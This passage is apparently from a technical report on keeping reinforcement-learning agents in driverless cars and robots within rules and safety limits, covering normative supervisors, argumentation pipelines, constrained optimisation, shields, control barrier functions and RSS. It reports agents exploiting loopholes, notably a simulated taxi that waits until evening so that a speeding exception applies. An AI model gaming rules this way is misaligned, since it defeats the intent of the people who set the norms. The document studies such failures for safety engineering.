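The alternative is to give the rules strict priority. The agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest task return. This requires no weight, but it has the same effect as an infinite penalty. A car using this method may never set off, because every kilometre on a real road carries some chance of a violation and staying parked carries none.

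Alcaraz relaxes strict priority by adding a tolerance, δ. Suppose the expected violations for three actions are 0, 0.2 and 1, and their task returns are 10, 15 and 20. Strict priority selects the first action because it has the fewest expected violations. With δ = 0.3, the second action also passes the first stage and is then selected for its higher task return. Someone still has to choose δ, and a tolerance is harder to justify for hitting a pedestrian than for touching a lane marking.

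A norm can also include a probability from the start. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a logic in which a designer could require a robot to stay out of a private room with a probability of at least 99%. A computer can then check whether a policy meets the requirement. Alcaraz objects that methods of this kind need a record of where each action leads from each state, and that this record becomes unmanageable in large environments.

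### The normative supervisor

A second score still requires a way to detect violations. In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues built a program for this called the normative supervisor. It uses defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for norms in which one rule can override another.

The logic has three kinds of rule, which together can express the earlier example of turning right at a red light. A strict rule always holds, such as "turning right counts as proceeding". A defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it, such as "proceeding at a red light is forbidden". A defeater blocks another rule's conclusion without establishing one of its own, and can express permission to turn right when it is safe. Neufeld argues that the temporal logics common in safety research suit simple constraints but express such exceptions awkwardly.

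At each step, the supervisor works as follows:

1. It turns the current state into facts, such as "the light is red".
2. It combines the facts with the norms and with a rule that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent chooses among the rest.
5. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor allows those that violate the norms least.

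This filter resembles the shields that designers use to prevent physical harm, but it can only react. In Neufeld's example, a vehicle's route crosses private land. The filter stops the vehicle at the boundary and forces it to turn back, although the vehicle could have chosen a lawful route at the start.

In the 2022 paper, Neufeld therefore also used the supervisor during training. It lets the agent act and issues a punishment if the prover finds the action forbidden:

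$$R_{\text{norm}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the norms forbid } a \text{ in state } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where p is any negative number. Neufeld proved that the size of p does not affect which policies are ethical, because doubling it doubles every policy's norm score and leaves their order unchanged. With strict priority, this removes the problem of choosing a penalty. With a weighted sum, the problem moves to w, since halving p means that w must double.

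The test was a small version of the video game Pac-Man on a grid of five by three squares, with 11 food pellets and one ghost that moved at random. Winning earned 500 points and eating the ghost another 200. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, defined eating a person as not benevolent, and said that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games and tested it in 1,000:

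| Training | Filter on during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| With punishments | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| With punishments | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Punishment alone cut violations to a sixth, but the agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. The filter alone prevented every violation, but it ruined the play of an agent that had never learned to play without eating ghosts. Combining the two worked best. The only violation was an accident, when Pac-Man collided with a ghost at the moment he ate the pellet that made ghosts edible. The weighted sum and strict priority gave identical results on this grid.

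Strict priority and weighting produced different results in a larger maze with two ghosts, where the agents estimated values from a few features of the scene instead of storing one for every state. Under strict priority, Pac-Man stayed at the starting point, where no violation was possible. The weighted agent won 91.9% of its games and ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with about 1,670 for the ordinary agent. Adding the filter reduced the number of ghosts eaten to 21.

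Neufeld then permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The weighted agent continued to avoid both because its inputs did not distinguish their colours. Once Neufeld added colour to the inputs, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. Similarly, a car cannot learn a special duty towards ambulances if its policy receives only "large vehicle behind".

### The taxi company and the police

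Neufeld's supervisor assumes that the norms and their priorities are already settled. Alcaraz's Pinocchio pipeline, written π-NoCCHIO, allows for disagreement about exceptions. It represents each interested party with an "avatar", a model of the arguments that party would make.

In the main example, an automated taxi is banned from stopping in the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis need an exception so that customers can get in and out, but accepts that the exception does not apply when the taxi is off duty. The police's avatar argues that it also does not apply on a high-speed road or when there is a parking space nearby.

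The program treats the ban and each objection as points in a graph, with arrows showing which argument attacks which. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats the process with the arguments that remain. Suppose the taxi is on duty and has stopped in a city street beside an almost empty car park. Nothing attacks "there is a parking space nearby", so the program accepts it. This argument defeats "this is a taxi", which was the only objection to the ban. The ban therefore stands, and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

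The police's argument prevails because the argument that there is a parking space nearby defeats the taxi exception in the graph. A ranking of the parties matters only if two arguments attack each other and the graph leaves the norm undecided. Whoever draws the graph's arrows therefore makes much of the ethical decision, and that person may work for the manufacturer.

During training, the agent learns two values for each action, the expected reward and the expected violations. Alcaraz illustrates the choice with a taxi that is about to collect a customer:

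| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stop in the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

Under strict priority, the taxi drives at 50 km/h to the parking space, which is the most rewarding lawful choice.

The experiments used a grid of ten by ten squares with roads, pavements and walls. The taxi had to collect a passenger and reach a building under three norms, which banned driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping in the road. Two million training steps took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. In the first version, the trained taxi scored 77 points without a violation, close to the best possible lawful score of 79. In another version, a simulated operator sometimes reinstated the speed limit when an exception would have applied, and the taxi learned to obey. When one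 violation was tolerated, the taxi cut across the pavement to save time.

These tests show that an agent can learn from the output of a structured argument. Alcaraz compared only two versions of the same design, so the tests do not show that a structured argument works better than a simpler list of rules and exceptions.

The pipeline also removes the avatars after training, partly to keep the parties' information private, though investigators could reconnect them after an accident. But in Neufeld's experiment, the agent that relied on training alone ate 142 ghosts, while the agent with a filter ate one. This result is a strong reason to keep a supervisor running in the vehicle. Computing time would not necessarily prevent this. Alcaraz's program resolved a graph of 2,000 arguments in about 6 milliseconds, though a vehicle would also have to extract the facts from its sensors.

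### When norms conflict

Neufeld considers a driver taking a dying child to hospital. One norm forbids speeding, and another requires it in such an emergency. If the second norm has priority, the supervisor treats speeding as fully compliant and issues no punishment, which is reasonable if the driver did not cause the emergency.

The same treatment is too lenient when the agent has caused the conflict. Suppose a car enters a junction it has no space to leave, and the lights change. It must now either block the crossing traffic or mount the pavement. If a priority rule makes mounting the pavement compliant, this part of the training gives the car no reason to wait before the junction next time. A small punishment for violating the overridden norm would give it a reason, but would also punish the driver with the dying child. Neufeld does not settle how to distinguish the two cases.

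π-NoCCHIO counts violations and looks ahead to later ones, so it can learn to avoid a junction where it would get stuck. In the basic version, however, every norm counts equally. Faced with failing to yield to a pedestrian (one violation) or crossing a solid line while slightly over the speed limit (two violations), the car would fail to yield. Alcaraz suggests ranking the norms or giving them weights. With weights, many minor violations can outweigh a serious one. With a ranking they never can, however many there are. Both options bring back the judgement that designers had to make when they set the crash penalty. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* sets conflicts between norms aside.

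### Duties that arise from a violation

Some duties apply only after another duty has been broken. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty obligations. A driver must stop at a red light, but one who fails to stop should at least clear the junction quickly.

Suppose a car has three options: stop at the line, drive through and clear the junction, or roll forward and stop in the middle. The first is obligatory. Because the car can do only one thing at a time, it follows in Neufeld's logic that the other two are forbidden. This conclusion follows from strict rules, so it overrides the weaker rule that would favour clearing the junction. The car receives the same punishment for both forbidden options, so training does not teach it to prefer the less dangerous one.

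Penalties of different sizes would help, such as −1 for driving through and −3 for stopping in the middle. Neufeld suggests grading penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates, but did not test whether an agent could learn from such penalties.

The problem is less severe when the second duty arises later. After a collision, the new state can include the fact that the car has hit somebody, and an ordinary rule can then require the car to stop and call for help. The agent can learn this duty only if the simulator continues the run after a crash.

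### Words such as "safe" and "reasonable"

Traffic law often relies on judgement, for example when it requires a reasonable speed for the conditions. Designers define such terms for the supervisor through counts-as rules. They might write that driving faster than 30 km/h in thick fog counts as unreasonable, then add rules for ice, crowds and school gates. Anyone can inspect these rules, but the list will always be incomplete, and the supervisor treats whatever the list omits as acceptable.

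An agent could also learn norms from what people do. Alcaraz discusses a method by Scheutz and Little that infers obligations from recorded behaviour. It assumes that the people in the recordings obey the norms, and it cannot distinguish a norm from a convenience. For example, it could conclude that people who take the lift to the tenth floor are obliged to avoid the stairs. In traffic, it could infer a duty to speed from habitual speeding. Alcaraz's own algorithm, ARIA, has the narrower purpose of searching data for exceptions to a norm that a person supplies.

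### Breaking a rule lawfully

A car may have to cross a solid line to pass an obstruction, or drive onto the pavement to let a fire engine through. Defeasible rules can express both cases as exceptions. But exceptions also give the agent an incentive to create the circumstances in which they apply.

In Alcaraz's grid world, the norms allowed the taxi to speed when it was running late, which in the simulation meant carrying a passenger in the evening. In a version with no cost for waiting before the pickup, the taxi waited until evening so that it could drive fast without violating the norms. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it with reports that people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside. Writing the exceptions more carefully would help, but Alcaraz doubts that designers can foresee every loophole, just as programmers have never foreseen every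 bug.

Under the proposed solution, whether an agent may use an exception depends on whether the agent caused it. If the exception arose from outside, the agent may use it when no compliant path leads to its goal. If the agent triggered the exception itself, it may use it only if triggering it was necessary to complete another legitimate task that it was pursuing. During learning, the agent estimates how likely each action is to disable a norm, and it counts as responsible if a different action would have made that less likely. It first minimises violations, then its use of exceptions that it caused, and only then maximises reward.

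A car that meets a broken-down lorry may therefore cross the line if there is no other way to its destination. Taken literally, the definition would require a ten-kilometre detour if one existed, though most people would expect the car to check for oncoming traffic and go round the lorry. The test of necessity needs a limit on how much inconvenience the car must accept, and setting that limit again means deciding what is "reasonable".

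### How much of this has reached products?

If Tesla's account of its training is accurate, products already on the market were trained with penalties in the reward. Such penalties do not guarantee that an agent will follow the rules, as the drop in CLEAR's traffic-sign score showed.

The public accounts from Waymo, Tesla and Momenta discussed earlier describe rewards, learned critics and checks on planned paths, but not a deontic theorem prover or a debate between stakeholders' avatars. The companies may use methods they have not disclosed, but the methods in the published experiments are far from usable in a car. Most of the agents stored a separate value for every state and action, which is possible on a grid but not with camera images. Neufeld found that even a modest increase in scale required choosing the right features by hand.

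The supervisor could be useful for judging actions sooner than for controlling them. A company could run it on recorded or simulated trips and count violations without letting it steer. The accuracy of the count would depend on the information the supervisor received. For example, whether a taxi should have stopped in the road depends on whether there was a free parking space nearby. If the perception system missed the space, the supervisor would classify an unlawful stop as lawful.

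## How do designers keep a learned policy within safe limits?

Rewards and norms shape what a policy tends to do, but even a well-trained policy can choose a dangerous action. Designers therefore add limits. Some are built into training and cap the average harm a policy may cause. Others work while the machine runs, through a component that can overrule the policy. Most of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually depends on a correct model of the machine and correct information about its surroundings.

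### A cap on average harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, the cost, to the ordinary model of reinforcement learning. The agent looks for the highest expected return among the policies whose expected cost is no more than a limit d:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

J_C(π) is the expected total of future costs, discounted in the same way as rewards. The designer still has to choose a value for d, but it can have a plain meaning, such as near misses per trip.

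An invented example has three driving policies:

| Policy | Return | Near misses per trip |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fast | 100 | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 90 | 0.2 |
| Slow | 60 | 0 |

With d = 0.2, the moderate policy is the best one allowed. A common way to find it is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

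Training raises the weight λ while the policy's cost is above the limit d and lowers it while the cost is below d. The moderate policy scores highest when λ is between about 33 and 150, so training can find a suitable weight without designers having to guess it. Until it does, the policy may exceed the limit.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep the policy near the limit throughout training. Their algorithm, CPO, repeats three steps:

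1. It runs the current policy and estimates its cost.
2. It estimates how much reward and cost each action adds, compared with what the policy usually does.
3. Among policies close to the current one, it picks the one with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is at most d.

"Close" means that the average D_KL between the two policies, the measure used in *World Engine*, is no more than a step limit δ. The predictions come from situations that the old policy visited, so they become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error:

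$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε_C is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any one state. This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the second term is 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so in this case the bound excludes nothing. The algorithm that Achiam and colleagues ran on simulated walking robots was also an approximation of the update in their proof.

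A more basic weakness is that the limit applies to an average. If the limit in the example were 0.3 near misses per trip, the best permitted behaviour would be to drive fast on one trip in three and moderately on the other two. The average would be exactly 0.3, but every third passenger would face the higher risk. Averaging can also hide differences in severity. Suppose a scrape counts as 1 and a fatal crash as 1,000, with a limit of 0.001 per trip. One scrape per 1,000 trips and one fatal crash per million trips would both meet the limit.

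Designers can instead give a cost of 1 to any trip with a crash and 0 to every other trip, without discounting. The expected cost is then the probability of a crash. But to show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes on fewer than one trip in a million, they would need about 3 million simulated trips without a crash, and they would have to repeat the test after each update. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) considers limits that hold only in expectation unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses. Such limits are still useful in training, because a policy that rarely approaches danger needs the later safeguards less often.

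### Finding the states that are already lost

Unlike Neufeld's normative supervisor, a shield against crashes has to look ahead and block actions that are harmless now but would make a crash unavoidable later. Its designers therefore first identify the states from which the machine can always stay safe.

In a simple example, a car drives along a strip of cells towards a wall at a speed between 0 and 3 cells per step. At each step, it lowers its speed by one, keeps it the same or raises it by one, and then moves forward at the new speed. The computation starts with every state in which the car has not hit the wall and removes states in rounds.

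- In the first round, it removes the states in which every action leads straight into the wall. At speed 2 with no cells left, even braking moves the car one cell too far. At speed 3, the same is true with no cells or one cell left.
- In the second round, it removes the states in which every action leads either into the wall or to a state already removed. At speed 3 with two cells left, braking takes the car to the last cell at speed 2, which is a lost state.
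- The third round removes nothing, so the computation stops.

| Speed | 0 cells left | 1 cell left | 2 cells left | 3 cells left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | lost | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | lost | lost | lost | safe |

The shield allows any action that leads to a safe state. With three cells left at speed 2, the car may brake or keep its speed. If it accelerated, it would reach the last cell at speed 3 without hitting anything, but it could not avoid crashing at the next step, so the shield blocks that action.

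If the obstacle can move, the computation has to consider every move it might make. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) treats this as a game in which the machine must have a safe reply to everything its environment can do. The resulting shield prevents every violation and interferes only when it has to. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states the guarantee that if a shielded run starts in a state from which the machine always has a safe reply, it remains safe during and after learning, whatever the policy does.

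This guarantee covers only the moves included in the model. In the 2017 method, the machine automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model excludes. If the model assumes that pedestrians never run, the shield is not guaranteed to protect one who does. The table of states also grows quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ states, far too many to list. Designers therefore compute shields for a simplified model meant to keep only what matters for safety, but it can leave out something important.

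### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield permits only the safest available actions, so on a real road it could keep a car parked. Giving norms strict priority could have the same effect. A probabilistic shield instead allows some risk of a bad outcome, up to a chosen probability.

The simplest check compares each action with the safest one and blocks it if the added risk is too large. But small risks accumulate. If every step adds a 1% chance of a crash, the chance of a crash over 20 steps is about 18%, even though each step passed the check.

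Even a shield that remembers every step cannot always enforce a limit on the probability of an accident without interfering with policies that already meet it. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved this with a small example. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into room 1 or room 2, each room offers one harmless action and one that always causes an accident, and the permitted probability of an accident is 50%. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always has an accident. When the robot chooses the harmful action in room 1, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done in room 2. Allowing the harmful action in both rooms is unsafe, but blocking it in either room interferes with a policy that takes it only in that room and so meets the limit.

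Heck and colleagues therefore give up some freedom and keep the guarantee. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds choices that the agent proposed, as long as the worst permitted policy still meets the limit. In one test, an agent trained for drone delivery without regard to safety had a 24.0% chance of reaching a bad state, against a limit of 20%:

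| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Check on each action alone | 24.0% | about 100% |
| Online | 16.0% | 53.8% |

Checking each action on its own had almost no effect here. On a larger map, it allowed 91.5% of choices with a risk of 13.9%, while the online shield allowed 73.3% with a risk of 19.7%, so the simpler method can do better when nobody needs a guarantee. The online shield handled at least 700 checks a second in the timing tests, but the largest model had only about 87,000 states, and the method assumes that every transition probability is known exactly.

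The limits Heck and colleagues tested, between 1% and 20%, are also far too loose for a driverless car. At the human rate used earlier, one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, the probability of a crash on a 10 km trip is one in 80,000. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests with limits of 1% and 0.1%, again in a grid world, where an agent could slip into lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to collect a reasonable reward but kept committing safety violations throughout training.

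### Shields for a machine nobody has fully modelled

Engineers usually have to estimate transition probabilities from data. If a car's brakes work in every one of 1,000 trials, the best single estimate of their failure rate is zero, and a shield built on that estimate would treat the brakes as if they never fail. But the data are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.37%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

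In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) keep the whole interval for each probability and build a shield that works for the worst values within those intervals. They also give the shield a risk budget. An action uses some of it, and the shield must divide the rest among the possible next states so that the total never exceeds the original limit.

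They tried the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Their shields met the required safety level, while shields built on single estimates often missed it when data were limited. But the method earned lower rewards when there were few samples, and in one version of Pac-Man the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield. With more data, rewards approached those of a shield that had the true probabilities.

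The guarantee held with 95% confidence, which leaves up to a 5% chance that the learned intervals do not contain the true values and the shield is weaker than guaranteed. The samples must also come from the system that the shield will protect. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took theirs from the simulator in which they then tested the agent. For a real car, more simulated samples would give a more exact estimate of the simulator but would not narrow the sim-to-real gap.

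Another approach is to learn how risky a whole manoeuvre is. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) give the example of accelerating towards a green light, which is safe at first but may leave too little room to stop when the light changes. Their agent moved through a small simulated city by choosing a direction and continuing to the next junction. A network estimated the probability that this whole stretch would be safe, and the shield made risky choices less likely in proportion to their estimated risk. On the larger map, an agent that learned these estimates during training committed 87% fewer violations than the unshielded version and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian one.

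This shield needs no model of how the city works, but it gives up the absolute guarantee of safety and only makes unsafe choices rarer. Ascari and colleagues also assumed that the safety rules were correct and the sensors free of noise.

Goodall's method uses a simple backup controller to provide a safety guarantee. The policy may act only if, after its next action, the backup could very probably return the machine to a region where it is known to stay safe. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The safety proof adds up the risk of each step, so limiting the total risk to 1% over 1,000 steps requires each step to be safe with a probability of 99.999%. Engineers therefore verify the backup instead of the neural network, which would be much harder to verify. But they must already have such a controller and know its safe region, and the machine's motion must be smooth enough for the method to predict.

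### Control barrier functions

Speed and distance vary continuously, so a table of separate states suits them poorly. Control engineers use a function h(x) of the state x instead. The function is positive while the machine has some safety margin, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. It is a control barrier function if there is always an available command that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

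for a positive constant α. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left, so it cannot become negative.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable function is the distance D minus the braking distance:

$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where v is the speed and b the strongest braking available. The distance alone would not work, because the brakes change the speed first and the distance only afterwards. If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/b, and the condition becomes

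$$u \le -b + \frac{\alpha\,b\,h}{v}$$

At 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the braking distance is 40 metres. The limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the policy proposes to hold the car's speed at a distance of 60 metres, a safety filter changes the command to braking at 2.5 m/s². The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, as *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) explains. The car therefore slows gradually, whereas the simplest shield would wait until the last moment and brake as hard as possible. The *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) lists adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and collision avoidance among the method's uses.

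The filter fails if its value of b is wrong. On a wet road that halves the available braking, the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s. At 60 metres the filter would still calculate a margin of 20 metres, although the car could no longer avoid the obstacle.

Finding a suitable function is easy for a car driving in a straight line but hard for a machine with many joints. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid writing one down by using reinforcement learning to train a backup policy that quickly returns the machine to a small region where a conventional controller is proven to keep it safe. Before each action, the program simulates the backup from the current state and restricts the command so that the backup can still return the machine to that region. Engineers don't have to verify the learned backup, because a bad one only shrinks the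 region where the machine is permitted to operate.

They compared this method with others on a simple simulated vehicle that had to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre. The path it had to follow swung 2.5 metres to each side, so every method had a reason to leave the lane. Each was trained 10 times and tested on 1,000 runs per training:

| Method | Runs without a violation | Typical sideways error |
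|---|---:|---:|
| Small penalty in the reward | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Large penalty in the reward | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m |
| Conventional barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m |
| Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.53 m |

The large penalty worked on this task but still allowed a few violations with a simulated quadrotor. The constrained methods did much worse than the barrier functions, as one would expect, because they limit only an average and the test required every run to be safe.

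The quadrotor test also showed why a filter should be present during training. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, no run was safe. Every run was safe when they added it only after training, but the quadrotor followed its path 41% to 45% less accurately. Neufeld's Pac-Man agent had similar difficulty when it was given a filter it had not trained with.

Yun and colleagues' proof assumes that the machine's motion is fully known and contains no randomness, which was true in their simulations. For uncertain motion, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the margin to hold up on average:

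$$\mathbb{E}[h(s_{k+1})] \ge \kappa\,h(s_k)$$

with κ between 0 and 1. Chance can still push the machine out of the safe region, and the longer it runs, the more likely this becomes. Suppose the margin starts at 1, never falls on average, varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05 per step, and never drops more than 0.2 below its expected value. One of the bounds they use then limits the probability of leaving the safe region to about 20% over 100 steps and 82% over 1,000. At ten steps a second, that is less than two minutes of driving. The real probability may be much lower, but the proof does not establish that.

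### How far behind should a car stay?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies this kind of reasoning to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car blocked on every side cannot escape one that drives into it. RSS therefore aims more narrowly for an automated car that never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

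For two cars in the same lane, the rule gives a minimum distance, written out in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020):

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

The follower's speed is v_r and the leader's is v_f. In the worst case, the leader suddenly brakes at b_max. The follower accelerates at rate a throughout its response time ρ, then brakes at no less than b_min until it stops.

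Let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of at most 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the follower and at most 8 m/s² by the leader:

- During the response time, the follower travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.13 metres to stop.
- The leader stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

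The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.13 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, a gap of two seconds. If the distance falls below this, the follower must make the "proper response", which here means braking at 4 m/s² or more after the response time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal proofs that cars following the rules do not collide lengthwise, whether they travel in the same direction or approach each other. In the second case, the drivers share the duty to brake.

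The result depends heavily on the values chosen:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---:|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Follower brakes at 3 m/s² or more | 58.8 m |

If the maker assumes the follower can brake at 4 m/s² but a slippery road allows only 3, the follower can keep the full 40.4 metres and still hit the stopped leader at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, which is sensible because the choice trades safety against road capacity. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,590 vehicles an hour at a distance of 40.4 metres and 2,670 at 22 metres. Other drivers are also more likely to move into a long gap, and each time the car has to slow down to restore the distance.

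RSS can work with any policy, including a learned one, because it checks only the car's behaviour. But it checks whether the car avoids blame, which is a lower standard than avoiding harm. The same-lane rule makes the following car responsible, so it can miss the needless braking that ITF warned about. Designers have to check for that separately.

### What runs in the car

The published shields mostly protect simulated agents. Waymo's onboard validation layer is the closest known equivalent in a large driverless service. Waymo says such checks are possible because its network outputs explicit objects, their properties and a map of the road, as well as internal signals that only another network can use. Checking a rule such as "do not drive through an object" requires a list of objects, which a network that turned images directly into steering commands would not provide.

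Waymo has not published the rules that this layer applies, how often it rejects a path, or what the car does next, so outsiders cannot tell whether the layer resembles a shield backed by a proof or a set of engineering checks without one.

A software check is useless if the computer running it fails, so a driverless car needs a fallback, which typically includes a second computer, a separate power supply, and backup steering and brakes. The fallback brings the car to a stop somewhere reasonably safe, a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. A gentle stop from 50 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about 7 seconds and 48 metres. The backup has to steer during that time and avoid whatever is ahead, so it needs working sensors as well as brakes. The two systems must also fail independently, because a second computer with the same software may crash on the same input.

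Remote assistance covers situations that are confusing but not urgent. A person in an operations centre looks at the car's camera images and answers a question, for example whether a worker's gesture means "go". This person cannot react quickly enough to handle emergency braking. If the video takes half a second to arrive and the person needs 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres before the person sends a command. There may also be too few assistants. If a power cut puts out a city's traffic lights and 400 cars ask for help at once, 20 assistants who need two minutes per car would take 40 minutes to answer them all. The car must therefore be able to wait safely without an answer.

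### When the shield has the same blind spot

Every shield, barrier function and safe distance in this section takes the positions of other road users as an input. If the perception system misses a cyclist, the policy may steer towards the cyclist and the shield will calculate that the path is clear.

In an invented example, the policy chooses badly in 10 of every million encounters, the shield catches 99.9% of those errors, and both rely on a perception system that fails to detect a person once in every million encounters. For simplicity, the example assumes that every missed detection leads to a dangerous action.

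| Dangerous actions per million encounters | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---:|---:|
| The policy chooses badly | 10 | 0.01 |
| Perception misses somebody | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 1.01 |

The shield removes about 91% of the danger. A perfect shield would remove almost none of the rest, because 99% of it comes from perception.

Waymo's design may have this weakness. The decoder that generates the car's possible paths also produces signals for validating them, and the paths and signals both depend on the same sensor-processing network. The validation layer is separate, but Waymo does not say whether it also receives information from an independent source. Kaypak and colleagues' method depends even more on sensing, since it learns the barrier function from a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe.

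One remedy is to have the shield detect objects independently of the policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect every object. If each misses one object in 10,000 and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same object once in 100 million. But errors often have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, or an unusual vehicle when both systems learned from the same data. If only 1% of one system's misses have a cause that also makes the other miss the object, both fail about once in a million, 100 times as often as if their errors were unrelated.

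The shield can also allow for what the car cannot see. A parked van may hide a child who could step out 10 metres ahead. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², the car can stop in time only if

$$0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{16} \le 10$$

which limits it to 9.3 m/s, or 33 km/h. This rule protects a child whom no sensor has detected, and the car needs only to recognise that the van blocks its view. It does not protect a person who stands in plain sight and whom the system classifies as a shadow.

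### What caution costs

Wider margins would make most of these methods safer but would also cause more false alarms. If each of 4,000 cars drives 300 kilometres a day and stops unnecessarily once every 1,000 kilometres, the fleet makes 1,200 unnecessary stops a day. Some of these stops will cause rear-end crashes or hold up ambulances. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make usefulness a requirement of RSS for this reason, warning that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

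A car that stops on a level crossing, in a tunnel or in front of a fire station can create a new danger, although many safety designs treat stopping as the safe choice. In the grid example, these places should be marked as unsafe states even at speed 0. The shield then has to keep the car from entering a crossing until there is room to leave it. The designers then have more to model, and a car that waits for a guaranteed exit may never get through a busy junction where human drivers edge forward.

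For some robots, stopping is dangerous. A quadrotor that switches off its motors falls. A humanoid that freezes in mid-stride topples over, and one weighing 60 kilograms can badly hurt a child standing beside it. Its emergency stop must keep the balance controller running while the robot lowers itself into a stable crouch, so the stop depends on software that the person stopping the robot may no longer trust. The backup methods of Goodall and Yun and colleagues suit such machines better than a power switch, because they require designers to specify a safe state and to check continually that the robot can still reach it. For a humanoid, that check would have to include the people around it, since a crouch that is safe in an empty room may bring the robot down on someone nearby.

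## What must the maker of a driverless car show, and to whom?

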